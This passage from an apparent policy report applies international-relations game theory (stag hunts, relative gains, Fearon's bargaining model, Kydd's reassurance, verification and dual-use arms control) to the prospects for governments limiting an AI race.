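| Dilemma of common interests (prisoner's dilemma) | Each side gains by racing or cheating whatever the others do | A definition of cheating, monitoring, and penalties or other means of securing compliance | SALT treaties; International Coffee Agreement |
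| Dilemma of common aversions, no favourite outcome | The parties make choices that don't match | Any convention that everyone knows | Driving on the same side of the road |
| Dilemma of common aversions, rival favourites | Each side holds out for the outcome it prefers | A rule that settles whose preference prevails, or when | Right of way at a crossing |
| Chicken | Each waits for the other to yield and neither does | Either a rule about who yields, or monitored mutual restraint | No-fault insurance agreements |
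| Stag hunt (assurance game) | Each races for fear that the other will | For Stein, usually nothing; sometimes assurances, and inspection where being let down would cost a great deal | Extradition treaties |

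## 1988 to 2016: bargaining, enforcement and treaties that change the game

Stein and Snidal sorted cooperation problems mostly on the assumption that each state wants to do well for itself. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, thought this left out realists' greatest fear, that a partner that gains more from an agreement may later use its extra strength against the state that gained less. Because no authority protects states from one another, a state may refuse a deal that would make it better off. Grieco couldn't see how Stein could openly adopt a "liberal" view of self-interest while claiming to start from the realist picture of states that can depend only on themselves.

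### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with an outcome as

V − *k*(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it minds a gap between them. If *k* is 0, the state cares only about its own result. Stein's pure competitor, which cares only about the margin, is the extreme at the other end.

As with Stein's competitive governments, enough of this concern changes the stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing keep their payoffs of 4 and 2, because they leave no gap. Racing alone goes from 3 to 3 + 3*k*, and holding back alone from 0 to −3*k*. With *k* = 0.5 the table is:

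| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −1.5, 4.5 |
| **A races** | 4.5, −1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, though neither side's technology has changed. The switch comes when *k* passes 1/3. (That matches the figure of 1/4 for Stein's version, which puts the same concern on a different scale.)

Concern for the gap makes cooperation harder even before the switch. The critical belief in this example is (2 + 3*k*) / 3, so it rises from 67 percent at *k* = 0 to 87 percent at *k* = 0.2. Two governments that care only a little about falling behind would still be in a stag hunt, but they would need to trust each other much more.

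How much concern it takes depends on how good mutual restraint is. If R were 6 instead of 4, *k* would have to pass 1 before racing became dominant. Snidal made a general version of this point in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He agreed that pursuing relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but found that it matters much less when the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors.

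Adding states can make a deal acceptable to a state that cares only about its margin over the average of the others. Suppose a deal gives A 2 and B 3. If B is the only other state, A ends up 1 behind and refuses. If eight more states get nothing, the average gain of A's nine rivals is 1/3, so A comes out well ahead and accepts. This offers little reassurance about AI, because people usually describe the race as a contest between two countries. A third country can also make things worse, because if the United States and China both hold back while it races, both lose ground to it.

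Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traces *k*, the concern for relative gains, to the constraints that states face rather than to a taste for being ahead. On this view, a gap matters if the state that is ahead can use it, for instance by attacking. So whether an American or Chinese government should mind a gap in AI depends on whether the country in the lead could use it to coerce the other, which is partly a factual question about the technology.

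Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) replied to one another in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* and still disagreed. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons states might be sensitive to gaps in gains.

Trade talks provided only weak evidence for the theory. Grieco had studied negotiations between the United States and the European Community over non-tariff barriers, and Michael Mastanduno had studied American dealings with Japan. Both found governments bargaining hard for advantage. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon pointed out that hard bargaining isn't enough to show a relative-gains problem. Leaders must also fear that the other side will use its gains to threaten or extort them later, and he found little sign of that. He also noticed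 that two states could usually avoid the problem by splitting the gains in a way that kept the balance between them, so the fear blocks a deal only if something prevents such a split.

That fear is more likely to arise over military technology than over tariffs, so Grieco's argument is probably stronger for AI than for the cases he used. If a lead in AI did bring the power to coerce, it would also violate Oye's condition for reciprocity, that one round must not change the payoffs of the next.

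### Power, and four kinds of problem

Stephen Krasner objected in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes like the battle of the sexes are more common in world politics than problems of cheating. His cases came from international communications, where governments often agreed that they needed common arrangements but fought over which ones to have. Once governments have found every improvement that helps all of them, any further gain for one is a loss for another, and Krasner argued that power then decides the outcome.

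He described several ways in which it does so. A powerful state can decide who takes part in the negotiation, commit itself first as a leader does in Snidal's comparison, or change the payoffs. In the example of the rival safety tests, B gets 3 if both use its own test and 2 if both use A's. Suppose A controls a large market and shuts out products that have passed only B's test, which lowers B's payoff from its own test by 2. B then gets only 1 from that test even if A adopts it, so B prefers A's test. Both sides will appear to cooperate fully afterwards, so a weaker state's compliance with a standard does not show that it liked the terms.

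In *Interests, power, and multilateralism* (1992), Lisa Martin also matched institutions to problems, but she used four types of problem instead of two. She asked when multilateral arrangements, in which the same general rules apply to every member, work well.

Institutions that must extend every benefit to all members alike suit coordination, where a settled rule enforces itself and states need only a forum in which to negotiate it. They work poorly for collaboration, because states must be able to punish a cheat, and these institutions have trouble withholding a benefit from a single member. Collaboration requires monitoring and penalties aimed at particular offenders.

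Her third type, suasion, arises when one state will cooperate whatever the others do, and the others know it. Her example was the Western embargo on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, which the United States and its allies ran through the Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM). Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, model this as a game between a player with harmony preferences and one with chicken preferences. With the payoffs used earlier, Washington restricts sales whatever the Europeans do. The Europeans get 3 if they also restrict and 4 if they sell, so they sell, and Washington gets 3 instead of 4.

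Rules alone won't help Washington here, since the Europeans are already getting what they most want. It has to lower their payoff from selling by more than 1, by linking the embargo to something else they care about, or else pay them not to sell. Martin thought NATO's budget had the same structure, with the United States contributing a disproportionate share. In AI, a government that would restrain its own companies whatever happened abroad would be in Washington's position. It couldn't offer that restraint in exchange for restraint by others, so it would need something else to bargain with.

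The last of the four is assurance, the stag hunt. Martin cited Stein's view that states in this situation need no regime, but also cited Jervis on mistrust and the game theorist Reinhard Selten on players who occasionally do something they didn't intend. These states need information about what the others want and are likely to do. Open domestic politics supplies some of it, because outsiders can watch a government reach its decisions, and regular exchanges between governments supply more. An assurance institution can therefore be light and doesn't need the power to punish.

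Selten's mistakes show how light it can afford to be. In the standard stag hunt table, A should hold back as long as the chance that B slips is below 1/3. If holding back alone is worth −6, the chance must be below 1/9. A 12 percent risk that a friendly rival will change its government, or lose control of one of its laboratories, would then be enough to make racing the better choice. Exchanging information doesn't remove that sort of risk. (Andrew Kydd's model of trust, which came later, deals with how a state can make its intentions believable in the first place.)

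Aggarwal and Dupont are more hopeful, and think mutual failure in a stag hunt "rather unlikely" because the good outcome is so attractive. Their more useful point is that the game fits goods that exist only if everyone contributes, so nobody can benefit without contributing. They cite financial stability, which needs all the major financial centres. AI restraint would be such a good if a dangerous system built by any one developer threatened everybody, because a developer that raced would destroy the safety it hoped to gain from the others' restraint. If each extra developer that held back made the world only a little safer, a developer could gain by racing while others held back, and the game would look more like a prisoner's dilemma.

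### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

Fearon's criticism was more basic than the others. He thought most issues involve two games in sequence, whereas scholars had been asking which one game each issue was. States first have a bargaining problem, because there are nearly always several ways to write a treaty and they disagree about which is best. Once they agree on a text, they have an enforcement problem, because each is usually tempted to break it. A few agreements, such as air traffic rules, need little enforcement, but he thought these were exceptions.

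Governments would face the bargaining problem over a limit on AI even if they all sincerely wanted one. They would have to decide whether to freeze capabilities where they are, which favours the leader, or let the laggard catch up first. They would also have to agree on what counts under the limit and who inspects whom.

The model has two states, A and B, and two possible treaties. An agreement produces total benefits of 1 per year. One treaty gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other reverses the shares. Until one side accepts the treaty that is worse for it, there is no agreement and each loses 1 a year. After they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which breaking the treaty is worth 5 a year until the other side notices. Then both race forever, and each loses 1 a year again.

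Take enforcement first. Let *r* be the yearly discount rate, so that a small *r* means that the state cares a lot about the future, and let Δ be the monitoring lag, the time that passes before the other side finds out and responds. A state with share *z* keeps the treaty if

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)],

where *a* is the yearly gain from cheating and *c* the yearly cost of having no agreement. The state with the worse share has the stronger reason to cheat, so it sets the limit. With *a* = 5, *c* = 1 and *z* = 0.1, the right-hand side is ln(6 / 4.9), or about 0.20. If *r* is 10 percent, the treaty holds as long as cheating comes to light within two years. An even split would hold with a lag of nearly three years. If cheating were worth 50 a year instead of 5, an even split would hold only if the lag were under four months.

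So far this agrees with the older theory that patience and good monitoring make promises hold. But in bargaining, each side can wait in the hope that the other will accept the treaty it likes less. Neither can be certain when the other will concede. If A knew that B would concede next month, A would wait, and if B knew that A would never concede, B might as well concede today.

In equilibrium, each side expects to gain as much as it loses by waiting a little longer. A loses 1.1 for each year without agreement, which is the 1 that it loses from having no treaty plus the 0.1 that it would have had under the worse one. If B concedes first, A gains an extra 0.8 a year from then on, which is worth 0.8 / *r* today at a discount rate of *r*. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is 8, and A breaks even on waiting if B concedes at a rate of about 14 percent a year. At 2 percent, the gain is 40,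 and a rate of just under 3 percent a year is enough. The same holds for B, so at the lower discount rate both sides concede more slowly and the average wait is longer.

| Yearly discount rate | Longest monitoring lag at which the treaty holds | Average wait for agreement, if neither side gives in at once |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 8 months | 1.2 years |
| 10 percent | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 percent | 10 years | 18 years |

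A long future therefore makes a treaty easier to keep but harder to agree on. Losses from having no treaty discourage delay. In Fearon's example, the better treaty is worth 1 a year more than the worse one, each side loses 5 a year without agreement, and the discount rate is 10 percent. With these numbers, the two sides settle within a year about 63 percent of the time. If two governments believed that an AI race was doing them great harm every month, they would have less reason to hold out for better terms.

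He also considered governments that don't know how much the other loses without an agreement. Suppose each side loses between 1 and 2 a year, and only that side knows the exact amount. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that loses 1.2 a year holds out for 11 years, one that loses 1.5 holds out for 4, and one that loses 2 gives in at once. A state shows that its losses are small by holding out. The less a state needs the agreement, the more likely it is to get the one it wants, which supports Krasner.

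(Fearon puts the average delay in this version at about 1/*r*, or ten years or so here. His formula gives the time at which the more stubborn of the two would have quit. Agreement comes when the first one quits, after about three years on average. The delay still grows without limit as *r* shrinks.)

The model's most restrictive assumption, as he acknowledged, is that only two treaties are possible. If the parties can offer any split and know each other's costs, standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know each other's costs, some equilibria have long delays and others don't. So the model shows only that patience can delay a deal.

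Fearon thought American officials were holding out for better terms in the disarmament talks of the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power for little in return. Matthew Evangelista had read the talks as deadlock, because most American officials seemed to prefer an arms race to any treaty that Moscow might accept. The two readings are hard to tell apart from outside, since either way the government turns down every offer. But a government that is holding out will sign when it gets its terms or loses hope of them, whereas one in deadlock won't sign anything.

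Agreements also depended on monitoring. Moscow refused inspections on Soviet soil because it expected the inspectors to spy. When the American envoy Averell Harriman denied that they would, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. Serious talks came when the two sides could monitor each other without inspectors. Each side could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from a distance, which helped make the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 possible, and satellites later helped make limits on missiles possible. After that, the hard part of the SALT talks was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

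The historical record can therefore mislead. States don't bargain seriously over treaties they expect to be unenforceable, so scholars mostly study negotiations where cheating was already manageable. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states promise only as much as they think they can enforce, so even a good record of keeping arms treaties is a poor guide to how well states would keep a more demanding one. The absence of serious talks about a limit on AI may likewise mean only that nobody yet knows how to check compliance.

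In Fearon's model, states should agree faster if the gains from an agreement will last only a short time, because they have less to win by holding out. But they also have less time to punish cheating. Two governments that expected a decisive AI capability within a few years would therefore have good reason to settle quickly, but also to doubt that the settlement would last.

### Treaties that change the payoffs

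The writers discussed so far took the payoffs as given or described a powerful state changing them for its own benefit. The economist Scott Barrett asked whether the parties could write a treaty that changes the game for all of them. His main example, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs).

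Protecting the ozone layer looks like a textbook free-rider problem. As Aggarwal and Dupont describe it, every country benefits from the others' cuts in CFCs, but each would rather keep using them as coolants, aerosols and solvents. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time to comply. It also restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, between members and non-members.

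The earlier example of ten states, where holding back means a net loss of 1.5 for a state, shows the effect. Suppose that members stop trading with non-members, and that each side loses 0.6 for every broken trade link. If five others have joined, a state loses 5 × 0.6 = 3 by staying out. By joining, it loses 1.5 plus 4 × 0.6 for its links with the four still outside, or 3.9, so it stays out. If six others have joined, it loses 3.6 by staying out and 3.3 by joining, so it joins, and so does every state after it.

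When all ten states are members, a state that left would save 1.5 and lose 5.4, so full membership is now an equilibrium. No membership is also an equilibrium. Barrett called the result a coordination game. In this report's terms, it is a stag hunt with ten hunters, like the move away from an outdated convention.

The protocol dealt with that as well. It would take effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In the ten-state example, a clause requiring seven ratifications would have the same effect. A state that signs early risks nothing, since the treaty binds it only once there are enough members to make joining worthwhile.

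Barrett argued that the threat to cut off trade was believable, even though carrying it out would hurt members too. Without the restrictions, CFC production could move to countries outside the treaty and undo the members' cuts. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to pay developing countries for the cost of complying, which brought in states that the threat alone might not have persuaded.

American officials estimated at the time that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no one else did. For the largest consumer, then, the game was already close to harmony, and substitutes were being developed. Trade restrictions better explain why so many smaller countries joined the treaty than why it got started.

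An AI treaty of this kind would deny countries that refused the limits advanced processors, cloud computing or access to markets. It could work on a country that needs what the members sell. It would have less effect on two rivals that can each manage without the other, and in a two-player race there is no group of members for the second player to join.

### A known danger and an uncertain one

Barrett then asked what happens when the danger itself deters cheating. If everyone suffers a catastrophe once their combined actions cross a threshold, a state that would otherwise cheat has a reason not to push the total past it. He and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with a laboratory experiment in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012).

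Their players were students in groups of ten. Each had €20 set aside and €11 to spend on twenty poker chips, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip put into a common pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged amounts, but the pledges were not binding.

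If all ten players contribute 15 chips each, everyone receives €32.50. If nobody contributes, everyone receives €16. A player who holds back one chip when the pool would otherwise reach exactly 150 saves €1 but loses €15. Each player therefore wants to contribute if the others will, which makes the game a stag hunt.

Other groups faced the same loss but knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. Beyond the first 100, each extra chip cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The chip costs the player who gives it €1 but is worth only 20 cents to that player, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip pays. It is worth €2 to the group, so the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

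The students behaved much as this predicts. Groups that knew the line mostly avoided the catastrophe. Groups that didn't know it agreed on ambitious targets and then contributed far too little. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference. Groups that knew the line still cooperated when they knew only that crossing it would cost each member between €10 and €20. In a second experiment, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the line was and found a sharp break between cooperation and collapse. With the payoffs above, the theory puts the break where the range of possible lines is about 16 chips wide.

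If governments behave like this, they might cooperate on AI without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, provided they agreed on which capability, or which step in development, would cause it. At present there is disagreement about both. Better tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore change the game governments are playing as well as inform them, as the discovery of how plague and cholera spread did for quarantine.

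Cooperation was easier in the laboratory than in the world in some ways. The ten players were equals with at most a few dozen euros at stake, and they knew that a threshold existed and that crossing it would hurt them all alike. A government may doubt that there is any threshold, or think that a rival would reach it first and suffer most. But players don't have to wait for the danger to become clear before cooperating. In the uncertain game, a fine of more than 80 cents for every missing chip would have made it worthwhile to contribute, though someone would have had to count the chips and collect the fine.

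## 1990 to 2023: how reassurance works and where it fails

Stein expected two states in a stag hunt to reach mutual restraint as long as each knew what the other wanted. Governments usually don't know what a rival wants. A state that arms out of fear and a state that arms to dominate its neighbours may buy the same weapons, and both will say they are afraid. The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out how frightened states might recognise one another, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

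### Security seekers and expansionists

In Kydd's model, each player is either a security seeker, with stag hunt payoffs, or an expansionist, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each knows its own type but can only guess the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the model with these payoffs:

| | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone |
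|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Expansionist** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The two types differ only in that a security seeker likes mutual restraint best and an expansionist likes racing alone best. Kydd defines "trust" as the probability one side assigns to the other being a security seeker. If they play only once, an expansionist always races, so a security seeker can hope for restraint only from another security seeker. The formula for the critical belief gives 1 / (1 + 1), so a security seeker needs trust of at least 1/2 to choose restraint. Below that, two security seekers both race.

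Announcing peaceful intentions doesn't raise trust, because an expansionist gains by making the same announcement. If the other side believes it and holds back, the expansionist gets 2 instead of 0. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises can be empty even when both sides are security seekers and know it. A security seeker that has decided to race out of caution would also promise restraint, because it gets 1 if the other side holds back and 0 if it doesn't.

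Actions can reveal more than talk. In Kydd's model, the players meet twice, and the first round is a scaled version of the second. Suppose trust is 1/3, too low for restraint in a single round, and both rounds have equal stakes. Everyone expects security seekers to hold back in the first round and expansionists to race, so each side bases its second move on the other's first.

A security seeker that holds back in the first round gets 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages 0. If the other side also held back, both do so again in the second round, which adds 1/3 × 2, or 0.67. A security seeker that races in the first round gets only 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 and nothing afterwards, because the other side now takes it for an expansionist, so it does better by holding back. An expansionist that races in the first round gets 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 and nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be peaceful,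 it loses 0.33 on average in the first round and gains 0.67 in the second by exploiting a security seeker it has fooled, for a total of 0.33. Expansionists therefore race, so holding back in the first round proves that a side is a security seeker.

The size of the first step matters a great deal:

| Stakes in round one, compared with round two | Security seeker: holds back / races at first | Expansionist: holds back / races at first |
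|---|---|---|
| 0.2 times | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.13 |
| Equal | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| 3 times | 0.67 / 1.00 | −0.33 / 2.00 |

When the first step is too small, an expansionist does better by pretending to be a security seeker, so restraint is weak evidence of intentions. Even a security seeker races when the step is too large. With trust at 1/3, the first round separates the two types if its stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second. An offer to delay one minor AI model would probably be too small to convince anyone, while closing the largest training site before the rival had done anything might be more than a frightened government would risk.

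This works because both types lose equally when the other side exploits them, but only an expansionist gives up a gain by holding back. The general condition in Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy players must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition may not hold. If a security seeker loses 6 instead of 1 when it holds back alone, it will accept first-round stakes of at most 0.18. An expansionist that still loses only 1 will pretend to be a security seeker at any stakes below 0.67, so no first step can prove good intentions.

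Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", by starting with smaller steps. That is true in this example, but only if the steps are sized very precisely. If *t* is trust, the first-round stakes have to be between 2*t* and 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*). At *t* = 1/10 the range is 0.2 to 0.25, and at 1/100 it is 0.02 to 0.0204. No government can size a concession that finely. Smaller steps still help, because expansionists then hold back only some of the time, so restraint is still some evidence of good intentions, though weak. However, racing in both rounds is also an equilibrium at every level of trust. Kydd set it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better.

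### Gorbachev's steps

Kydd applied the theory to the start and end of the Cold War. He largely accepted the traditional account of its origins, in which a security-minded and initially trusting United States faced a suspicious and perhaps expansionist Soviet Union. On this view, mistrust between two peaceful states was not the main cause.

In Kydd's account of the end of the Cold War, Mikhail Gorbachev changed American minds by doing things an expansionist leader would not have done. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed roughly twice as many missiles as the United States. Gorbachev then withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, told the United Nations in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, and let the countries of Eastern Europe go their own way in 1989. Washington had largely dismissed an earlier, smaller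 gesture, his suspension of nuclear tests in 1985, as propaganda.

Other scholars doubt that the two governments came to trust each other. *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of Sebastian Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), examines the same arms proposals, treaty and withdrawals. Offensive realists such as Rosato hold that great powers can hardly ever be confident of one another's intentions, and he thinks American and Soviet leaders remained uncertain.

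The Soviet economy was also failing. An expansionist state that could no longer afford its army might have made some of the same cuts, so they may be better evidence of weakness than of goodwill. An AI company that paused training while it was short of money or chips would create the same doubt. Kydd's theory also doesn't explain why Soviet aims changed, because it takes each side's type as given. He used the history to illustrate his theory and did not claim to have tested it. Some equilibrium of the model would fit almost any course of events, given suitable assumptions about what each side believed.

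### Stag hunts in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory stag hunt, run by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990), involved no expansionists. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each picked a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number picked in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1, but a player who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned only 10 cents. The rules were common knowledge, and nobody could gain by picking a lower number than the rest of the group.

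In the first round, 33 of the 107 players picked 7 and only 2 picked 1. After each round they learned the lowest number in their group, and by the tenth round 77 of them were picking 1. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and most eventually reached 7. Players who changed partners every round didn't settle on any one number.

Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Picking one number higher costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least as high, so it pays when the chance of that is at least 1/2. In a pair, the partner must therefore be at least 50 percent likely to go that high. In a group of fifteen, if the others decide independently, each of the fourteen must be at least 95 percent likely to. Under the same assumptions, the figure would be 84 percent for five AI companies whose restraint was worthless unless all of them held back. A stag hunt that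 needs every leading company as well as Washington and Beijing is therefore harder than one between the two governments alone.

Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1992) let players send messages before choosing. Each player chose between a safe option worth 800 points and a risky one that paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise, so the critical belief was 0.8. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome in the later rounds. When one player could make a nonbinding announcement of their choice, 53 percent of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91 percent did.

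In that game, though, a player who takes the safe option gets 800 whatever the other does, and so has no reason to lie, which means Aumann's argument doesn't apply. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) reproduced the benefit of talking, but found that messages helped less when they changed the payoffs so that each player wanted the other to take the risk in any case. Gary Charness (2000) found that one-way messages still worked well with such payoffs, provided the sender wrote the message before choosing what to do. Talking seems to help people coordinate more than the theory predicts, at least when no player is an expansionist.

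Yoder and Haynes added expansionists, players with prisoner's dilemma payoffs. At Purdue University, 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played Kydd's two-round game repeatedly with randomly assigned partners. The computer told each player whether their own payoffs were those of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, and gave the chance that their partner had stag hunt payoffs, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second round. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned an extra 50 cents if they were right. They couldn't send messages.

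The direction of the results matched Kydd's logic. Among players who held back in the first round, the share with stag hunt payoffs rose from less than 60 percent when the round was nearly worthless to nearly 85 percent when its stakes were highest. Two security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had moderate stakes, because higher stakes deterred them from holding back and lower stakes let them learn little about each other.

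But cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicted. Two security seekers should always have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. When the chance of a peaceful partner was 1/3, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the stakes were at or near the level most favourable to cooperation. The starting level of trust mattered a lot, though Kydd thought it would not prevent reassurance. Yoder and Haynes had also chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, after earlier trials at low trust had gone badly.

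Students playing strangers for about a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, which can talk for years and consult experts. But the students, unlike governments, knew the exact odds that a partner was peaceful and exactly how much they would lose by a mistake, and many still raced against someone who wanted to hold back.

### When inspectors see too much

Governments can also try to limit arms without trusting each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) noted that states spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, although agreed limits could have preserved the same balance of power for less money. They doubted that fear of cheating was enough to explain the lack of such agreements. If a state let inspectors go anywhere at any time, its rival would discover cheating at once, and it would no longer matter whether the state was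 a security seeker or an expansionist.

In their model, one state might arm and the other watches. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating isn't worthwhile. But it must not reveal so much about the first state's forces that the watching state would rather attack, or build weapons to defeat them, than keep the deal.

Suppose that cheating is no longer worthwhile once inspectors would catch at least 60 percent of it, but that inspections good enough to catch 40 percent already reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. No level of inspection then avoids both problems. If a better method revealed that much only when it caught 80 percent, any level between 60 and 80 percent would work.

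In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing else of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. Even a state that could quickly build a decisive weapon could reach one, because a rival that sees the cheating immediately is no worse off than with no deal. For AI, that holds only if restraint doesn't slow the rival's response. A government that had broken up its best research team and let its data centres go to other uses would need time to restart. However, Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm.

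Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States couldn't confirm the suspension from a distance, and had learned about much of the earlier concealment only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and protected him. Meanwhile, the CIA was backing plots to overthrow him and had placed its people on inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at these sites, and senior American officials concluded that it had weapons to hide.

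A rival's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is cheating. Britain had no plans for aggression between the world wars, but it resisted inspection of its forces. Its ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies it had, and that France would then stop trusting British promises of protection. The naval treaties of the period did not need inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. The powers could not check limits on aircraft or soldiers this way, and they agreed to none.

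Coe and Vaynman also explain the INF Treaty differently from Kydd. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own sites. After 1985 they proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without recording the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

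Both explanations could be partly right, since Gorbachev might have admitted inspectors to reassure Washington. But if he admitted them because he had decided they could do little harm, he was taking little risk, and in Kydd's theory a low-risk step is weak evidence about intentions. The treaty would then show that well-designed monitoring can work without much trust.

Coe and Vaynman say three features should make this problem milder. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, although the American infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might doubt its neutrality. Satellites and other sensors can reduce the need for visits. Open societies are easier to check from outside.

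They drew their evidence from three settings they selected, not from a count of all failed negotiations. Those settings account for almost 40 percent of military spending over the past two centuries, but the danger of exposure did not necessarily cause that share of the world's arming. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that verification becomes relevant only when both sides are willing in principle to make a deal, which resembles Wagner's warning about deadlock. Vaynman has since turned to domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty that comes with a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Jervis had treated a possible change of government as a reason not to rely on a rival's restraint.

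### Which technologies governments can limit

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and some pairs are much easier to tell apart than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) applied Jervis's idea of distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons to military and civilian uses. The two versions of a technology are easy to distinguish if they look different, come from different factories, appear in different places and take a long time to convert. They also asked how far a technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. The more widespread it is, the more an inspector learns about other things while checking it.

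They classified 24 weapons technologies and compared the attempts to limit them:

| | Few uses elsewhere | Built into many forces and industries |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles after about 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Production of nuclear material: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

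Nuclear inspections succeeded even though a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But nuclear plants were separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so inspectors could learn little else of military value. Inspections also let the Soviet Union see that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

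Military spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to recognise. In the 1960s each superpower could identify the other's, but by the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. By then, armies and businesses both depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the first, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon.

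The two theories overlap, but they differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but agreed to limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe think missiles had become easier to identify. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and space rockets from similar pads, often with the same boosters, but it later moved its missiles into silos. This mattered only if satellites could see the silos, so the two causes are difficult to separate.

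Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail. Telling a military AI system from a civilian one would require access to the system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because the same methods are used in so many other weapons and products. This is a prediction, since AI isn't among their 24 cases. They would probably have excluded it anyway, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons.

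The prediction also concerns a cap on building the most capable systems. Such a cap would cover civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea for the 1930s, when governments could have made armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but civilians would have lost their cars and trucks. With AI, the loss to civilians would depend on how much of the civilian benefit came from systems above the cap.

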